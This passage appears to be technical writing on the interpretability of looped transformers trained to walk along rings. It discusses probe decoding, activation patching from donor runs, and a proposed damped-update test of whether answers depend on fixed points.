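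Linear probes could decode successive nodes of the walk from the state after successive passes. When a model had at least as many passes as hops, it usually advanced about one hop per pass. A model with only four passes advanced several hops in each.

To test whether the model used these states, Sesodia and colleagues replaced its activity with activity from a donor run that had the same ring but a different starting node. They did this only at the positions where the model writes its answer, then ran the remaining passes. In two of three trained models, any replacement after the second pass made the model give the donor's answer every time. In the third, this happened only with replacements after the sixth pass.

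The donor's answer is expected whether the copied state holds the current node of the walk, the starting node or the final answer. A donor with a different ring can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the donor's ring leads from 3 to 5 to 8, and the receiver's ring leads from 8 to 2 to 6. If the copied state holds the current node, it holds 8 after the donor's two hops, and the receiver should answer 6 after two more hops along its own ring. This combined walk occurred in only one of five models with four layers and eight passes, and in none of the models with two layers and sixteen passes. The first experiment therefore shows that the copied activity affects the answer, but in most of these models there is no support for the claim that it works as a pointer to the current node.

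The experiment was also not designed to test fixed points. These models have no input injection, and they add a different learned vector to the state before each pass, so the update rule changes from pass to pass. A state that one pass leaves unchanged may change on the next. During the walk, the state has to keep changing for the model to advance. A model that finishes early might settle at a fixed point afterwards, but that point would store an answer the model had already computed.

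Neither study shows that the network's answers depend on the fixed points. Blayney and colleagues found fixed points but didn't test for this dependence. Sesodia and colleagues tested whether answers depend on the network's state, without looking for fixed points.

One possible test would change the path to a fixed point without moving the point itself. If F is one complete pass through the block, the experimenter could replace it in a trained model with the damped update

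h(t+1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α F(h(t), x)

for some α between 0 and 1. If F leaves a state unchanged, so does the damped update, and the reverse also holds. The two rules therefore have exactly the same fixed points. Damping turns an eigenvalue λ into 1 − α + αλ, which keeps stable points stable but usually changes how fast the state approaches them. With λ at 0.5 and α at 0.5, the new eigenvalue is 0.75, and the damped model needs about 20 passes to get as close as the original gets in 8.

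If the answer depends only on the fixed point, the damped model should give the same answer once it settles there. If the model works through the problem one pass at a time, as the ring-walking models seem to do, mixing each state with the previous one should often disrupt the computation. An unchanged answer would be more informative than a changed one, because a changed answer could also mean that damping had led the model to a different fixed point or through states that its layers can't handle.
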